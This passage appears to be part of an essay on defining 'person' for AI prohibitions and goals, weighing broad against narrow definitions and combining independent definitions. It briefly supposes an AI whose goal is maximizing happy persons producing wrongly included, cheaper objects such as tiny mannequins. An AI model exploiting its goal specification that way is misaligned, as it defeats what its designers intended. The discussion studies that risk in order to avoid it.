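*Person* is harder because people disagree about whether a broad or a narrow definition is more cautious. An AI with a rule against killing persons might count everything that could be one, including embryos and elephants. Some people would consider that sensible caution, but the broad definition wouldn't avoid the moral dispute, because to others it would amount to a ban on abortion, which they regard as a serious harm to women.

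A broad definition is also dangerous in a goal. If a system must not kill persons, counting too many things as persons mainly limits what it can do. But if its goal is to create as many happy persons as possible, it could make wrongly included objects that are easier to produce, such as Yudkowsky's tiny mannequins. A goal would need a narrow definition that counts only clear cases, but a system with such a goal might neglect anyone left out, such as newborn babies if the definition followed Warren's list of traits too strictly. A system could use a narrow definition in its goal and a broad one in its prohibitions, but people would then have to check both.

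Combining several definitions can make a prohibition safer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two independent safeguards each fail at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n² cases. For example, if two independent definitions each wrongly leave out one person in 1,000, an AI that has to protect anyone included in either definition would leave one person in a million unprotected. Definitions that come from the same texts, or from the same superintelligence, wouldn't be independent, and might leave out exactly the same people.

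Nobody can prove that a broad definition includes every person, because stating that claim precisely would take another definition of *person*. But a broad definition would be easier to test than an ordinary one, because testers could ignore everything it wrongly includes and look only for people it leaves out.
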